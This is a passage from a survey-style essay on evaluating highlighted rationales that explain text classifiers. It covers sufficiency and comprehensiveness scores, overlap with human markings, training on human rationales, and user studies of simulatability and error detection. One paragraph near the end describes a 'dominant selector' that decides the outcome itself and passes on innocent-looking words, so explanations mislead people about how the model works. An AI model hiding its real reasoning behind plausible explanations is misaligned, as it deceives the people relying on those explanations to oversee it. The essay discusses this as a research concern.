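They also measured RoBERTa's accuracy when it received only the human rationale. Sufficiency was nearly the same on MultiRC (0.85) and on film-review sentences, but compared with using the full text, accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on the film-review sentences. A rationale can therefore lower the model's confidence while helping it answer correctly, presumably because the annotator removed distracting sentences.

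When RoBERTa was also trained on rationales alone, its accuracy improved on four of the six datasets, and by a significant amount on e-SNLI. Some of the low scores for human rationales evidently come from testing a model on fragments it was never trained on.

### Overlap as evidence of faithfulness

A high overlap score doesn't show that a rationale is faithful, because the calculation doesn't use the model's behaviour. A separate highlighter, like the one in the beer example, would get the same score whichever classifier it was paired with.

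In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that faithfulness was almost uncorrelated with human overlap on e-SNLI, with correlations below 0.04 in absolute value for all three language models they tested. They used about 400 examples for each model. For each explanation, they kept the fifth of the words with the highest importance scores and measured how much of the prediction survived, then repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. Their measure of faithfulness, the win rate, is the share of random selections that preserved less of the prediction than the explanation did.

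With samples of this size, the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1. The win rate is also unstable. For attention in a small Llama model on e-SNLI, it was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. A noisy measure of faithfulness would correlate poorly with anything. Still, the result doesn't support using overlap as a substitute for a faithfulness test.

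The comparison in Muscato and colleagues is less clear-cut. Two BERT models for hate speech, which learned from human rationales in different ways, were equally accurate. Their token F1 scores against the human rationales were 0.41 and 0.65, but their comprehensiveness was almost the same (0.424 and 0.417). The model with the higher token F1 had better sufficiency (−0.013 compared with 0.160). Each result comes from a single random seed.

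A faithful rationale can have little overlap with the words people would mark. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, studied classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. In one review, the highlighted words included "My" and "family", which the classifier apparently associated with fakes. Hardly anyone would mark these words as evidence of fraud. But people are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the BERT classifier is right 89.8% of the time, so it must use clues that most people miss. A researcher who chose explanation methods by their overlap with human markings would discard the ones that reveal those clues. The researcher would also discard methods that reveal when a classifier relies on a prejudice, which is what an explanation should show in that case.

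### Rationales that nobody can read

There is also a good case that an explanation fails if its reader can't connect the highlighted words with the decision, even if those words did determine the output. A reader shown "My family" can at least form a hypothesis and test it by editing the review, but a list of commas and sentence fragments gives them nothing to start from.

Namazov and colleagues came across this problem with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their classifier, trained on equal numbers of cases with and without a violation, reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then extracted rationales with MaRC, which optimises a mask, and ISR, which picks the most influential result from several scoring methods. MaRC did much better than random scores on both normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, while ISR did so only on comprehensiveness.

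MaRC looks especially successful by these measures, but when the classifier received only MaRC's rationales, its F1 score was 0.58, not much better than the 0.51 it reached with random words. It reached 0.73 with rationales from plain attention, whose normalised sufficiency was close to the random level.

The legal evaluation covered ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One expert read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported a violation. A second expert then read the rationales from MaRC, ISR and the first expert without seeing the rest of the text. For each set, the second expert judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there had been one. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines on twelve pilot decisions.

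ISR's rationales failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven, mainly because they made no sense. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", stray dates, or clauses that broke off just before the important fact. The first expert chose 91 passages totaling 3,959 tokens, about 44 per passage. MaRC's 168 passages totaled 5,183 tokens, about 31 per passage, so MaRC showed the reader more text in smaller pieces.

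Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. The evidence for this is thinner than their paper's title suggests, because a single expert made all the final judgements. Unreadable fragments also make it unclear what the classifier's reasons were. The problem could be the classifier or the extraction settings, which allowed ISR to return pieces of only five tokens. Highlighting the same words in the full text would have helped distinguish these explanations, because the reader could have seen the sentence around each fragment. The study does show convincingly that good deletion scores don't guarantee a rationale that a lawyer can use.

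Because experts are expensive, Namazov and colleagues also asked three language models to make the second expert's judgements. The highest agreement with the expert was a κ of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), for Llama 3.1 on whether a rationale was sufficient. On the same question, Mixtral scored 0.22 and Gemma 2 scored −0.03. Giving the models examples of the expert's judgements raised Gemma's score to 0.20 but lowered Llama's to 0.30. No model exceeded 0.29 on whether the rationale supported a violation. The sample of 30 sets of rationales is too small to rank the models. All three are open models from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems could do.

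### Training on human rationales

If models neglect the words people consider important, one remedy is to train them on those words. Kamp and colleagues tested this on six datasets with four transformers of 110 to 160 million parameters. They added a second loss term, which is low when the last layer's attention weights match the human mask. Counting the different versions of the datasets, there were 14 tasks, each run with three random seeds.

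| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Of these, consistent across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

Human rationales thus raised the average in about half the tasks, roughly as expected if they made no difference. The clearest gain was for BERT on recognising arguments, where the F1 score rose by 14% on topics that were not in its training data and by 1% on familiar topics. This difference makes sense because the rationales steer the model away from the vocabulary of particular topics, but the other three models did not show the same benefit.

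Contrary to their expectations, Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency did not predict which rationales would help, and that the models tended to classify a text correctly when its rationale alone reproduced the prediction poorly. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to pick out the rationale words. They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

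Metzner and colleagues asked whether rationales are worth the annotators' time. They started with 87,252 of their cancer pathology reports, each labelled with one of 69 sites. They then added each of the specialists' highlights, usually a dozen or so words, as a training example with the report's label. As a control, they added the same number of complete new reports instead. They tested a standard transformer for medical texts and a version with an extra attention mechanism for phrases. Macro F1 gives every cancer site equal weight, however rare.

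| Added to the training reports | Standard: accuracy | Standard: macro F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| 94,176 rationales, least sufficient removed | 89.0% | 0.586 | 90.4% | 0.620 |
| 80,950 rationales, stricter filter | 88.8% | 0.580 | 90.4% | 0.610 |
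| 96,679 further reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

New reports helped more than rationales in every column, so Metzner and colleagues advise anyone who wants accuracy to label more reports. This is clearly right for the standard model, but with phrase attention, rationales gave most of the improvement in macro F1 that new reports did, even though the average rationale has 14 words and the average report almost 600. Filtering the rationales by sufficiency had no consistent effect.

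Results were erratic with fewer rationales. For thyroid cancer, the standard model's F1 score was 0 without rationales, 0.226 with 100 rationales for each of ten common sites, and 0.089 with 1,000. Models trained on rationales alone did worst, with an accuracy of about 80%.

Adding rationales made the phrase-attention model's attention overlap more with the specialists' highlights. But for attention on single words, adding new reports had a similar effect.

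In hate speech research, too, the explanations look better but the benefits are less certain. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), training on human rationales changed the correlation between attention and human markings from negative to positive, but the model did worse than BERT-based baselines on one of the fairness measures. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports closer agreement with human rationales and accuracy 8.9 percentage points above BERT's. But the trained model is a version of RoBERTa, and ordinary RoBERTa already agreed with people better than BERT did, so the comparison with BERT overstates what the rationales contributed.

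### Whether rationales help people predict a model

A more direct test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports tests of five explanation methods, based on over 2,100 responses. In one task, people predicted the model's output for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. LIME helped with both tasks on tabular data, but no method definitively helped with both on text.

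Arora and colleagues thought that guessing a model's output might be too hard a test, so they added an easier one. Their 173 participants first guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. They could watch the prediction change as they typed. Most groups saw highlighted words after guessing on the 20 training reviews, but no group saw them on the ten test reviews, so that the test measured what people had learned.

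One explanation came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT, and it matched BERT's predictions for 88.2% of reviews. One group saw this model's highlights, and another also saw lists of the 20 words most typical of each class. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose prediction people reversed | Average fall in confidence at test (points) |
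|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same with word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people reverse predictions while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared at test time. LIME did not help in either phase. In the LIME group, 67% of the first substitutions were on the top fifth of highlighted words, so the participants had not simply ignored the highlights.

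Only the word lists led to a significant improvement at test time. They describe the classifier's general behavior rather than the reason for one decision, so they are not rationales. They also come from a different model. For predicting or manipulating a classifier on new texts, a short summary of its general behavior may be more useful than a highlight that applies to a single review.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) replaces the human participants with a language model, GPT-5-mini, which predicts how another model will answer altered questions. Rewriting the most important piece of evidence as fluent prose helped only very slightly. A language model may use explanations differently from a person, but the result fits the idea that lack of fluency is not the main problem with highlights.

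Jacovi and Goldberg point out that simulatability tests, which measure how well people can predict a model's outputs, won't necessarily detect a dominant selector. Such a selector determines the outcome itself and then passes on innocent-looking words. These words could help people predict the model very well while leaving them wrong about how it reaches its outputs.

### Whether rationales help people catch mistakes

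In many applications, a person has to decide whether to accept the model's answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied this with tutors and online participants who made decisions about tutoring. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow it. Highlighting words in the text had no significant effect (*p* = 0.48), so there was no clear evidence that highlights either misled people or helped them notice the error.

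The fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which focused on claims where the AI assistant had low confidence, had a more encouraging result. Showing people the evidence and search results without the assistant's verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims where the verdict was correct. On claims where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. No other form of assistance in the study improved accuracy on the first group of claims without reducing it on the second.

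People in this study could compare the evidence with the claim and reach their own conclusion, so the evidence could be useful even if the assistant had not relied on it. Someone who wants to know why the assistant gave a wrong verdict would still need a faithful explanation.
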